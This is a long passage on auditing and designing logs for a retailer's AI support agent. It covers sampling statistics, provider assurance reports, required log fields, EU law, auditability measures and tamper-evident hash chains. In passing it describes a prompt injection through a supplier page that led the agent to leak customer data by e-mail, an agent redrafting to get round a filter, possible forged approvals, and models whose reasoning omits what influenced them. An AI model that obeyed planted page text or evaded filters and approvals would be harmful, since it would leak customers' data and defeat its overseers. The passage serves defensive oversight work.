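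In November she has the agent pay five test refunds of $20 to invented customers, and five correct entries appear in the log store within a minute. The payment company happened to respond quickly, so the tool never used its back-up route. If she had read the source code first, she would have seen that route and could have delayed the payment company's replies on a test copy of the system, which would have immediately exposed the missing log entry. She still couldn't have learned from any test in November that logging was off in June.

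Comparing the whole ledger with the log would have exposed both faults. In NIST's terms this comparison is an examination rather than a test, because the assessor only analyses existing records. Assessors who consider examination weaker than testing could easily skip it, even though it is the most informative check available.

Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. If the retailer had deleted its June ledger, the assessor could not tell whether the log for that month was complete. Ross and Pillitteri classify this as "other than satisfied", as they do when the evidence points to a fault. The report should state whether the evidence was missing or pointed to a fault, since the retailer would fix a short retention period differently from a broken log.

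### Tracing in both directions

A trace-back test links a real action to its log record. The assessor can start from either the action or the record, and each starting point reveals faults that the other misses.

She starts from a known action and looks for its record. The action may be a refund from the ledger or one she has just caused herself. Checking in this direction reveals missing entries, such as those from June. It also reveals entries with the wrong customer or amount, provided she compares the fields rather than just confirming that an entry exists. She should also match payments to entries one to one. Otherwise, if a network fault makes the refund tool pay twice and log once, both payments will appear to have a record because they match the same entry.

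The assessor picks a log entry and looks for the action it records. For an $80 refund, she checks that the customer received $80 on that day. This check finds entries for things that never happened. The refund tool might write "paid" when it sends the request, without waiting for the payment company's answer, so a rejected payment would still be logged as paid. An employee might also add false entries to account for money he has taken. She would miss both kinds of entry if she worked only from the ledger, because there would be no payment to start from.

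The refund service's ledger is a fairly good starting list because it is independent of the log. But someone who has stolen the agent's credential might bypass the refund service and pay himself through the payment company's website. The ledger and the log would still agree, because neither would contain the payment, but the payment company's statement would show it. Before tracing anything, an assessor should compare the statement's monthly total with the ledger's, which takes a few minutes.

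Verifying a control is easier than published remarks about logging might suggest. In *A09:2021* (2021), the logging entry in its list of ten major web security risks, OWASP described the category as challenging to test and said that testing often comes down to interviews or asking whether anyone detected a penetration test. In the 2025 edition, as copied in myctrl.tools' *Security Logging and Alerting Failures*, the category is "incredibly difficult to test for" and accounts for only 723 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It is on the list because practitioners have voted for it in a survey, now for the third time. OWASP also changed the name to emphasise alerts, and MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025* lists it as "Logging & Alerting Failures".

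Much of the difficulty probably comes from testing remotely. A scanner can detect a web page that exposes customer records, but it can't detect an entry that a server failed to write to a private disk. The retailer's assessors have accounts on the log store and a copy of the ledger, which largely removes this difficulty for refunds. Actions that leave no second record are still hard to check. When the agent retrieves a passage from the document store, no money moves and no outside company sends a statement, so if the log omits the retrieval, the assessor may have nothing to compare the log with. For those actions, she has to create known events by asking the agent questions that require a particular document, then look for each retrieval in the log.

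### Design and operating effectiveness

A control can fail because its design is wrong or because a good design did not work in practice. If the refund tool pays first and logs the refund afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment without a record. An assessor can find this design fault by reading the code, even if no crash has ever happened. A better design writes a log entry before paying, pays only if the log store confirms the entry, and adds the outcome later. The nine days in June were a failure of operation, which could happen with either design if an engineer can switch off logging and leave refunds running.

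Independent accountants draw this distinction in SOC 2 reports, which describe the controls of service companies such as cloud hosts and model providers and follow the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company had suitable controls in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether those controls operated effectively throughout a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. A retailer with a well-designed log that had problems in June could get a clean Type 1 report dated 1 November. A Type 2 report for April to September should mention the problems, but it might miss them, depending on which records the accountant sampled.

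Evidence that a control operated has to come from the period being assessed. In an example from the NHS guidance, health organisations must acknowledge each high-severity cyber alert from NHS England within 48 hours, and assessors review a sample from the past twelve months to see whether they did. The written procedure would only establish that somebody is responsible for acknowledging alerts, so assessors need the dated acknowledgements to confirm that it was done, including when many staff were away.

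### How many records to check

A person has to judge whether an entry explains why the agent paid, and that person will read only a sample. If 5 per cent of the entries are defective, an assessor who reads twenty-five chosen at random, a common sample size in audits, has about a 28 per cent chance (0.95²⁵) of seeing only sound entries and missing the problem.

To rule out a defect rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, she needs a sample large enough that, if the rate were 5 per cent, the chance of finding no defects would be below 5 per cent. For a sample of *n* entries that chance is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.051 for 58 entries and 0.048 for 59, so she needs 59. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent she needs 299 entries, and for one in a thousand she needs 2,995. Dividing three by the rate is close enough for planning.

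These numbers apply only if the sample contains no defective entries. If one of the fifty-nine is defective, she can no longer rule out a defect rate of 5 per cent. To allow for one defective entry, she needs a sample of ninety-three. She should choose the sample size and the number of defects allowed before she starts reading, because an assessor who keeps adding entries until the result looks acceptable will eventually get an acceptable-looking result.

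A clean sample of fifty-nine entries is also weak evidence that rare faults are absent. If the agent pays 150 refunds a day, it pays about 27,000 in six months. A fault that affects one in a thousand would affect about twenty-seven of them, and the sample would have a 94 per cent chance of missing them all. Sampling can show that the log is generally reliable, but a careful thief would try to keep fraudulent entries that rare, so detecting fraud requires a search for the patterns it leaves.

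These calculations are valid only for a random sample, in which every refund in the period has the same chance of selection. The assessor can number the ledger entries and use a random number generator to select them. If the support manager picks the entries, the calculations don't apply, even if he is honest, because people tend to pick records that are easy to find.

The June outage shows how much the method of selection matters. It lasted nine of the period's 183 days, or about 5 per cent. If refunds are spread evenly, a random sample of fifty-nine will include at least one from those nine days about 95 per cent of the time. If an assessor instead picks ten days at random and checks six refunds from each, she saves work and gets a slightly larger sample of sixty, but she will miss the outage about 60 per cent of the time because she has only ten chances to pick one of its days. She will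 certainly miss it if she takes all sixty refunds from September.

### Behaviour that varies

Some controls depend on the model's behavior, which may vary between attempts. Suppose the retailer had instead built its refund log with a line in the system prompt telling the model to call a note-writing tool after every refund. The assessor might request ten refunds and find only nine notes.

The requirement was an entry for every refund, so the control has already failed and she can report it. The head of engineering may reply that the agent works nine times out of ten and that the slip is minor, but ten trials are too few to establish that success rate. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95 per cent interval for nine successes in ten runs from about 55 per cent to 99.7 per cent. An agent that succeeds 55 per cent of the time would still get nine or more right out of ten about one time in forty, and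 one that succeeds 99.7 per cent of the time would slip at least once in ten attempts about equally rarely. With 150 refunds a day, the agent could be leaving out anywhere from one note every few days to sixty-seven a day.

The same caution applies after a repair. If the engineers reword the system prompt and the next ten trials all succeed, the interval still extends down to 69 per cent. Ninety successes in a hundred trials would narrow it to between 82 and 95 per cent, which is precise enough to show that the control is inadequate.

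More trials help only with the conditions they cover. The calculation treats each trial as an independent draw with the same chance of success. A hundred repetitions of one polite request measure the agent's response to that request, but they don't show how it would respond in a forty-message conversation, to a customer who writes in Polish, or after next month's model update. The assessor should vary the wording, length and language, and report the results for each group separately if they differ. Attackers will look for the worst case, so an average over friendly requests would mislead the board about the risk they pose.

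For logging, the retailer can avoid the problem by having the orchestration software write the entry whenever it executes a refund. The model then has no role in logging, so a few tests and the ledger comparison are enough.

### Relying on a provider's report

The retailer's scope document excludes the model provider's machines and relies on the provider's assurance reports for them, which is normal practice. According to the notes on Revision 5, assessors do not re-examine a shared control for every system that uses it, but they do verify that the system uses it. For the retailer, this means reading the provider's report closely enough to see whether it applies.

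The assessors first read the report's description of the system to see what the report covers. Providers often sell several products, and a SOC 2 report on the main model service may omit a trial feature that the retailer's engineers switched on in May. The report may also leave out companies the provider relies on, such as the cloud host that owns the computers. Accountants call this a carve-out, and the assessors would need the host's own report to cover the host's controls. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional, so a report on security alone may contain little about how long the provider keeps customers' messages.

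The dates a report covers often cause problems. Suppose the retailer's assessment covers records from April to September 2026, and the provider sends a Type 2 report for October 2025 to March 2026. The report is recent but covers none of the assessment period. Providers commonly offer a "bridge letter" for the gap, in which management says that nothing important has changed. This is a statement, the weakest evidence in the ranking, but it is better than nothing, and the retailer can cite it if it turns out to be false.

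The assessors should also read the accountant's test results, not just the opinion, because an accountant can give a favourable opinion overall and still record exceptions, such as three former employees whose accounts stayed open for a month. A certificate provides less detail. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, for example, confirms that a company's security management system meets an international standard, but it contains no test results.

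Many reports have a section called "complementary user entity controls", which lists duties that the provider leaves to its customers. Typical duties are protecting access keys, removing the accounts of people who leave, and reviewing one's own logs. The accountant's conclusions depend on customers doing these things. If the retailer keeps its access key in a file that forty people can read, the provider's clean report does not show that the retailer's use of the service is secure. The assessors can add each duty to their scope as a separate item and look for evidence that the retailer performs it.

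When a supplier does an organisation's monitoring, the NHS asks assessors to obtain the contract, check that it contains an agreed process for investigating and reporting alerts, and find out whether the organisation understands the supplier's tools and regularly reviews which logs they use. These are sensible checks, but most of the evidence they produce will be documents. The retailer can sometimes get better evidence without touching the provider's machines. For example, it can create a spare access key, revoke it at a known time, and send a harmless request with it every minute until the provider refuses. This takes a quarter of an hour and tests a duty that both companies share.

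## What the logs must record

An assessor learns little from matching refunds to log entries if the entries omit the facts an investigator will need. The retailer could have an entry for each of its 27,000 refunds and still be unable to tell who asked for any of them. So the scope document has to name the events that must produce an entry and the fields each entry must contain.

A field belongs in the log if it answers a question somebody is likely to ask after an incident. The table lists the main ones for the retailer's agent. Every entry also needs a time, the name of the component that wrote it, and the task number that links it to the rest of the trace.

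| Event or fact | Fields to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | Customer account, method of log-in | Who asked for this? |
| Agent identity | Agent's name and version, credential it used | Which software acted, and with what permissions? |
| Session | Conversation number, position of the step in the task | What came before and after? |
| Model and system prompt | Exact version of each, model settings | Which model ran, under which instructions? |
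| Retrieved documents | Identifier, version and source of each passage | What text could have influenced the agent? |
| Tool call | Tool name, full arguments | What exactly did the agent attempt? |
| Result | Value returned, payment or message number | Did it happen? |
| Filter decision | Filter version, decision, rule that matched | Did a filter check this, and with what outcome? |
| Approval | Approver, time, decision, exact content approved | Did a person agree to this action? |
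| Retry | Attempt number, reference to the earlier attempt | Had the same request already failed or met a block? |
| Error | Type of error, component, next step taken | What failed, and did anything happen anyway? |
| Delegation | Agents on both sides of the handover, permissions passed on | Where did the task start? |
| Configuration change | Old and new values, author, time | Was the system the same last week? |

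Several of these are easy to record badly. An entry that reads only "e-mail sent" lets an investigator count messages but not find out who received them. She needs the full arguments of the tool call, which for an e-mail are the recipient, subject, text and attachments. A model's name may also be too little to identify it, because a provider may use the same general name for a different model after each update. The orchestration software should record both the name it requested and the exact version the provider returns with each reply.

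Investigating something like the kettle incident takes more than a document's identifier. The retailer imports suppliers' pages every night, so by the time the analyst opens the page, the supplier may have replaced it with a clean one. The retailer can solve this by keeping old versions and logging a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. If the hash in the log matches a stored version, the analyst knows she is reading the text the model processed. The retailer needs the stored versions as well as the hash because nobody can reconstruct a page from its hash.

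The logs need to link each error to any retry that follows it. If the payment company is slow to reply, the refund tool may record an error even though the customer already has the money, and a second attempt could pay her twice. An investigator can use an attempt number and a shared payment reference to distinguish two attempts at one refund from two separate refunds.

When an engineer switched off refund logging for nine days in June, that change should have been logged. The refund log couldn't record it while switched off, so another system, such as the cloud platform's administrator log, has to record changes to logging. The logs don't need to record delegation yet, since the retailer has only one agent. If the retailer later adds a complaints agent that passes refund tasks to the support agent, each handover will need its own entry, or those refunds will appear to have started with the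 support agent.

### Published requirements and common formats

These requirements come from the March 2026 draft of OWASP's chapter *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, so the retailer should check the wording in AISVS 1.0 before citing them. At Level 1, the draft requires security metadata for each interaction, such as the time, user and session IDs, model and system-prompt versions, a hash of the input, a confidence score, filter decisions and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Level 2 adds enough detail about filter decisions to audit the filters, and a structured format that different tools can share, with at least the model, the provider, the type of operation, and the numbers of input and output tokens.

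These lists omit retrieved documents and tool arguments. Approvals appear only at Level 3, where the draft requires an approval chain and an audit trail for security-critical actions that an agent takes on its own initiative. A log could therefore meet the Level 2 requirements for log content without containing the kettle page or the e-mail's recipient. The chapter mainly concerns requests to a model, and AISVS covers agents in chapter 9, so the retailer needs to read both chapters and probably add its own fields.

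Under the draft, the log should also contain no prompts or replies by default. It should include full text only when software detects a security event, such as a filter trigger, or when explicit user consent and a documented legal basis require it. This protects customers, but no filter reacted to the kettle page, so a system that followed the default strictly would have kept only a hash of the input by the time the alert came at 14:05, three minutes after the agent had processed the question and the page.

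One workable compromise is to hold recent text briefly in a separate, restricted store and copy it to the log if there is an alert. The retailer and its assessors should agree beforehand whether this temporary store counts as logging. Supplier pages contain no customer data, so the retailer can keep old versions of them.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for tracing software, supplies common names for many of the fields. Its traces consist of spans, each of which records one operation with its start, end and a reference to the operation that triggered it. The project's conventions for generative AI define operations such as `chat`, `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, and fields such as `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.tool.name`. Together, these operations and fields cover all the items in the AISVS draft's shared format. Prompts,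 replies, tool arguments and tool results are optional fields that the retailer has to switch on.

Common names let an analyst search one field across products from different vendors. But the conventions were still in development in 2025, when the project replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alert rule that searched for the old name would have stopped matching after an upgrade, without any error message. The scope document should state which version of the conventions the retailer uses. Approvals and system-prompt versions will probably need fields that the retailer defines itself.

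Engineers mostly use traces to find slow or broken software, so they often keep only a sample. If the retailer keeps one trace in ten, it loses the records of about 18,000 of its 20,000 daily tool calls. The sampling rate is a single setting, so assessors can check it in a few minutes.

A log format designed for auditing would avoid some of these problems. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a trust level. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires in February 2027. The retailer's engineers may find useful ideas in it, but a contract shouldn't treat it as an established standard.

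### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. A shop's support agent is probably not high-risk, though the company's lawyer should confirm this.

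For most systems, the article specifies what the logs are for but not which fields they must contain. The system must be able to record events relevant to three tasks: identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. A company still has to work out which events those are. The article doesn't mention tool arguments, retrieved documents or approvals.

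The EU AI Act sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. These fields would help an investigator examine a wrongful match but would not be enough to examine a missed one, because the Act does not require logging the input from searches that found nothing.

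More detail should come from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, and EN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts in 2025. A company that follows EN 18229-1 will be presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A scope document that relies on either standard should give its edition and status.

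### Measuring how much a log can explain

The board needs more than a list of fields to judge how good the retailer's log is. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for this. It starts from the five parts of the verdict an auditor has to reach about an action and matches each one to a dimension of the record.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
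| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate, record fidelity |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage, gap burden |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether it complied? | Structural policy decidability rate, audit detection latency |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness, attribution chain depth |
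| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Integrity strength (from no protection to digital signatures), verification cost |

Suppose that after the kettle incident the retailer adopts a rule that the agent may not send e-mail without a support worker's approval. The next week, the agent sends 1,000 e-mails, and 960 of them have a log entry. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that have any log entry, so here it is 960/1,000, or 0.96.

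Record fidelity measures how complete those entries are. For each logged action, the auditor calculates what fraction of the fields needed to reconstruct its effect are in the record, then averages the fractions. An e-mail might need five fields: time, recipient, text, attachments and delivery result. If every entry lacks the attachments, fidelity is 0.8. The forty missing e-mails don't lower it, because the average includes only logged actions. The retailer could raise its fidelity by deleting its worst entries, so the two figures need to be read together.

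Lifecycle coverage is the fraction of a task's phases that the log records. Suppose a task has six phases: the agent looks up a customer, it drafts an e-mail, a filter blocks the draft, the agent writes a second draft, a support worker approves it, and the e-mail tool sends it. If the log contains only the lookup and the sending, coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and an auditor can't tell whether the e-mail was routine or a second attempt to get round the filter.

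Gap burden is the total length of the missing phases, measured in steps or in time. Nian and colleagues add it because a phase coverage of 0.9 could mean a gap of one step or of a thousand. They acknowledge that neither phase coverage nor gap burden can show whether a missing approval phase means that nobody recorded the approval or that none took place. They suggest explicit markers for entering and leaving a phase, but regard the problem as open.

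The policy decidability rate is the share of rules for which an auditor can tell from the record whether they were followed. It covers only "structural" policies, which a program can check, such as a requirement for prior approval. It excludes a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because somebody has to judge the text. The rate also counts every rule equally, so if the retailer can check nine of its ten rules, it gets 0.9 even when the tenth is the refund limit. The other measure in this dimension, audit detection latency, is the time between a violation and the earliest point at which an auditor could detect it from the record. If a log reaches the SIEM once a night, this could be almost a day.

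Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose record contains the whole chain from the component that acted to the person who started the task. For an e-mail, this chain is the e-mail tool, the agent and the customer. If 700 of 1,000 e-mails have the full chain, 260 lack only the customer, and 40 have no log entry, completeness is 0.7. The average chain depth is 2.62, counting three for a full chain, two for a chain without the customer, and zero for an e-mail without a log entry.

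Even a complete chain can point to the wrong source. In the kettle incident, it would lead from the e-mail tool through the agent to a customer who had only asked about her kettle, when the actual source was text on a supplier's page. Nian and colleagues allow for this by replacing the chain with a network when several components jointly produce an outcome. To build that network, the retailer has to link each tool call to the passages in the model's input at the time.

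Nian and colleagues call a run of the agent auditable only if seven of the measures meet thresholds that the deployer sets. They give no guidance on choosing the thresholds and have not yet tried all five dimensions together on one live system. The retailer's scope document already requires an entry for every refund, which amounts to a coverage threshold of 1. Assessors need a count from outside the log to measure coverage, such as from the delivery company's list of sent messages, just as they need the ledger to trace refunds.

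Recording this much need not slow the agent noticeably. The researchers report tests of Aegis, a program by members of their group that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a record before the call runs. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 calls. At that rate, it would add less than three minutes in total to the retailer's 20,000 daily calls. Aegis recorded arguments, outputs, decisions and approvals, but only part of the chain of responsibility. It also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, which would mean 240 a day at the retailer. These errors would matter much more if the retailer used Aegis to block calls than if it only wanted the records.

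A company that buys a finished agent can't easily calculate these measures before signing a contract, so Nian and colleagues offer an "Auditability Card" with six questions for the seller. Five correspond to the dimensions, and the sixth is about what happens when logs are missing or separated from the system that produced them. The seller's answers would not be proof, but they would give the assessors specific claims to check.

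### One missing field

Coverage and fidelity don't measure whether the logs record the approvals the rule requires. Reconstructing what an e-mail contained and where it went doesn't require knowing who approved it. The retailer could therefore record all five necessary fields for its 960 logged e-mails and reach a fidelity of 1 without recording any approvals.

Nian and colleagues give a checkable rule three possible outcomes: comply, violate and undecidable. By their definition, an auditor can decide a rule π only if the records of the steps that could help to decide it, taken together, include every field in the set F that π needs. It follows, as their Proposition 1 states, that π is undecidable if at least one field in F is missing from all of those records.

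For the rule "no e-mail without approval", F includes the approval. The retailer's log has no approval field, so the auditor can't decide whether the week's e-mails complied. Finding the forty missing entries would raise coverage to 1, but the auditor still couldn't decide. Logging more e-mails in the same format wouldn't help either. Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, but it is a good reason to check the list of fields before counting entries.

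The proposition applies to the whole record, which may include several systems. If support workers approve e-mails in a separate ticket system that stores the task number, an assessor can use that number to match approvals to e-mails. She should check the ticket system before reporting that approvals are missing.

The auditor has to check that the approval field is present and filled in for every logged e-mail. Suppose engineers tried out an approval button, and only one of the 960 logged e-mails has a recorded approval. The proposition no longer applies, because the field isn't absent from every step, but the auditor still can't tell whether the other 959 e-mails were approved.

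Even if the log has an approval field, the auditor can't conclude that the retailer complied while forty e-mails are missing from it. All 960 entries may contain a valid approval, but any of the missing forty may have gone out without one. She can still report a violation as soon as she finds one reliable entry for an e-mail that nobody approved.

Investigators can sometimes recover information missing from the logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that embeds statistical signals in each agent's text as the model generates it, so that an auditor can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With all agent identifiers removed, the method attributed 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of the output to the right agent, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for the alternatives. But a retailer that rents its model probably couldn't add such signals, and they contain no information about what a support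 worker approved.

### Deriving the fields from the rules

The retailer should derive its log format from its rules, because one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. For each rule, it should list the facts an auditor would need to decide whether the rule was followed, identify the event at which each fact becomes available, and name a component that can record it.

| Rule | Fields needed to decide it | Where to record them |
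|---|---|---|
| No e-mail without a support worker's approval | Message approved, message sent, approver, decision, both times | Approval screen and e-mail tool |
| No refund above $100 without approval | Amount, currency, outcome, limit in force, approval reference | Refund service |
| No customer record sent to an address that is not on her file | Recipient, address on file at that moment, whether the message contains a record | E-mail tool and customer database |
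| No refund after a filter has blocked the same request | Request number, attempt number, filter decision, outcome | Orchestration software |
| No change to the system prompt without a second engineer's review | Old and new versions, author, reviewer, times of review and change | Version-control system |

A yes-or-no field can't show whether an e-mail followed the approval rule. A support worker might approve a reply to one address, and the agent might then change the recipient before sending it. The field would still read "approved: yes". The approval screen should therefore store a hash of the exact message the worker approved, including the recipient, and the e-mail tool should store a hash of the message it sent. If the hashes match and the approval came first, the e-mail complied. The model must not be able to write the approval entry, because a manipulated model could forge one.

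If a fact can change over time, the logs should record its value at the time of each relevant action. For example, the retailer should log the customer's e-mail address that was on file when an e-mail went out. Otherwise, if a customer updates her address in July, an auditor who compares a May e-mail with the July address will report a violation that never happened. The auditor could also miss a real violation if a thief changes the address on file after receiving the data. Refund entries should also include the limit in force at the time, especially if the board raises it to $250 in December.

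A blank field can be ambiguous. An empty approval field for an e-mail might mean that nobody approved it, that approval wasn't required yet, or that the approval screen was down. Separate values for "refused", "not required" and "unknown" remove most of this ambiguity.

Working backwards also exposes rules that a program can't fully check. For example, the log can store a filter's label saying that a message contains a customer record, but the label may be wrong. The auditor can use a program to check whether the retailer followed the labels, but has to read a sample of messages to find out how reliable they are.

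Before the retailer builds anything, an assessor can test the log format on three invented e-mails: one that clearly complied with the rule, one that clearly violated it, and one with the approval missing. She gives a colleague only the proposed fields, and he should judge the e-mails compliant, in violation and undecidable, respectively. If he can't distinguish the first two, the format lacks a field. The test takes perhaps an hour. If the retailer discovered the gap only after six months of normal operation, nobody could check the e-mails from those months.

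### When the assistant reads a file and the log omits it

Large, established products can have this kind of gap too. In August 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's own documents, could summarise a file for a user without naming the file in the audit log's entry for the conversation. Microsoft fixed the fault that month, and Korman criticised its decision not to notify customers.

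In the terms of *Auditable Agents*, whether coverage was complete depends on what counts as an action. Every conversation had an entry, though with a missing field, but some file reads had none. Counting file reads as actions is more useful to an investigator, who will usually start with a file and look for who read it. If an employee had used the assistant to read salary records before leaving for a competitor, a search for that file could have returned no entries, just as it would have if nobody had read it.

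A customer could have found the gap only by comparing known file accesses with the log, because auditing was on and the settings would have looked correct. Correcting the software doesn't add the missing names to old entries, so a file's absence from entries made before the correction is weak evidence that it wasn't accessed.

The retailer can rely less on the assistant's own record by having the document store log each passage it releases. The assessors can then compare the two records. They should repeat the comparison after updates, because a vendor may change what its product logs without telling the retailer.

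### Whether to log the model's written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or call a tool. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* lists this reasoning among the things to record. Pillar Security's *Insufficient AI and Agent Interaction Logging* gives the example of an agent whose log contains its tool calls but not its reasoning, so investigators can't reconstruct why it used a sensitive tool.

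The reasoning can save time. If the trace of the kettle conversation contains a sentence about following an instruction on the product page, the analyst can go straight to that page. But a model generates its reasoning in the same way as its other text, and may leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models may leave out less, but an investigator can't assume that the reasoning is complete.

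Logged reasoning proves only that the model generated certain words at a certain time, not that the words are true or that they explain why the agent acted. If the reasoning contains "the support manager has approved this", the auditor still needs an entry from the approval screen to confirm it. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so the log doesn't record the exact words the model generated.

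Repeated trials are better evidence of a cause. The analyst can rerun the kettle conversation on a test copy, with and without the page, using the versions recorded in the log. If the agent sends the e-mail in twenty of a hundred runs with the page and in none of a hundred without it, the page almost certainly contributed, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

The retailer should probably log reasoning where the provider supplies it, in a separate field labelled as model output. The reasoning often repeats customers' details, so few people should have access to it. The AISVS draft has a Level 1 requirement that only authorised users can view agents' decision paths and reasoning traces in workflow displays. The assessors should also run the reconstruction test with the reasoning field hidden, to check that the analyst can still list every document the agent retrieved, every tool it called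 and every result it received.

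## Protecting logs, keeping them and limiting personal data

Even when every field in a log is filled in, an investigator has to decide whether to trust the entries. Suppose an employee of the retailer has refunded $85 to a friend and has write access to the log store. He can change the amount to $25, delete the entry, or switch off logging before the next refund. The log will look normal in each case, so the scope document also needs conditions on who can change the log and how the retailer would detect tampering.

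### Separate storage, clocks and an alarm for silence

The Singapore government's *Logging and Monitoring* controls (a different document from the Canadian one with the same title) require a system to store its logs separately from the component that generated them. For example, an application server should send each entry to separate storage as soon as possible after the event, and a cloud platform's audit logs should be kept in a separate system or account. An attacker who takes over the retailer's refund server can then send false entries or stop sending them, but can't reach the entries already stored.

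Storing logs separately achieves little if the same password opens both the agent's system and the log store. The orchestration software's credential for the log store should only allow it to add entries. Engineers who run the agent may need to read the log but should not be able to change it, so somebody else has to administer the log store. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, also recommends recording who accessed the logs, with what level of permission, from where and when. In a small company, one person may run both the agent and the log store. The practical remedy there is write-once storage, which prevents anyone from deleting an entry before a set date.

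An assessor can test all of this in an hour. She creates a test entry, then tries to overwrite and delete it, first with the agent's credential and then with an engineer's account. Every attempt should fail and appear in the access record.

The assessor should also check that the components' clocks agree. The kettle customer wrote at 14:02. If the e-mail tool's clock runs five minutes slow, its log will show the leak at 13:57, before she had asked anything, and the analyst may look for another cause. Clock errors also make it hard to confirm that a support worker approved each e-mail before it was sent, because the approval time comes from the approval screen and the sending time from the e-mail tool. Every component should set its clock from the same source and record times in one time zone, normally UTC. To test this, the assessor sends one request through all the components and compares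 the times they record. Agreement to within a second is probably good enough for a shop.

The retailer also needs an alarm for when log entries stop arriving, since nobody noticed the nine days without refund logging in June. The agent pays about 150 refunds a day, an average of one every ten minutes but far fewer at night, so an hour without an entry may be normal. A better signal is a heartbeat, a harmless entry that the refund tool writes every five minutes. If two in a row are missing, the SIEM alerts the analyst on duty. The heartbeat has to pass through the same logging setting that the engineer switched off, because a general signal that the server was running would have continued throughout the nine days. The assessors can check the alarm by having an engineer switch off refund logging on a test copy whose alerts go to the real analyst.

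None of the 21 controls in Singapore's list covers clocks or an alarm for missing logs, so a retailer that copied the list into its scope document would have to add both.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues, whose measures of auditability include one for the integrity of the record, rank protection on a four-step scale.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No way to verify the record | Anyone with write access can change an entry unnoticed |
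| 1: append-only | The store does not allow anyone to delete or reorder entries | No cryptographic link ties the entries together, so everything depends on the store |
| 2: hash-chained | A hash links each entry to the one before, so an edit invalidates later links | Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
| 3: signed | A digital signature on each entry or batch lets an outsider verify it without relying on the original system | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false entry |

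A digital signature is a number that software computes from a record with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. Very few systems sign their records. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two included any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection for records.

The scale is useful for describing a log, but a higher level isn't always safer. Engineers can replace a whole hash chain if it sits on a disk they control, but they may well be unable to alter append-only storage run by another company. For production systems, the AISVS draft requires some protection of log integrity but doesn't specify which kind, giving cryptographic signatures and write-only storage as examples. An assessor should note the level and then work out who would have to cooperate to falsify a refund entry, because the level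 hardly matters if one engineer could do it alone.

### A chain of four refunds

In a hash chain, software computes each hash from the new record and the previous hash. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, whose results are too long to work out by hand, but a toy function can show the principle. It adds the refund to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits.

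The chain starts from zero. A first refund of $42 gives 42 × 37 = 1,554, so its hash is 554. The second refund is the employee's $85, which gives (554 + 85) × 37 = 23,643 and a hash of 643. The last column shows what happens if he later changes his $85 to $25.

| Record | Refund | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42 | 554 | 554 |
| 2 | $85, changed to $25 | 643 | 423 |
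| 3 | $19 | 494 | 354 |
| 4 | $63 | 609 | 429 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain from the start will get 423 for record 2, where the log has 643. Records 3 and 4 no longer match either, although he didn't touch them, because the wrong hash feeds into every later one. To hide the edit, he has to replace all three hashes. In a log with a year of later entries, he would have to replace millions, which a computer could do quickly. The edit could still be discovered if someone else has a note of the original 609.

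The toy function gives him an easier option. If he also changes record 3 to $239, then 423 + 239 = 662, the same total as the original 643 + 19, so the hashes of records 3 and 4 don't change. The only hash he still has to replace is record 2's. Real logs use SHA-256 because nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute record that keeps the later hashes the same.

### What a chain misses, and how anchoring helps

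A valid chain doesn't prove that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tamper-evident logging system for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If the refund tool's back-up route issues a refund without writing an entry, the chain links the entries before and after it, and every link is valid. The assessor needs the ledger to find the missing refund.

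Someone can also delete records from the end of a chain without breaking it. If the employee deletes record 4, the remaining three records form a valid chain that ends in 494. Only someone who holds record 4, or its hash, can tell that a record is missing.

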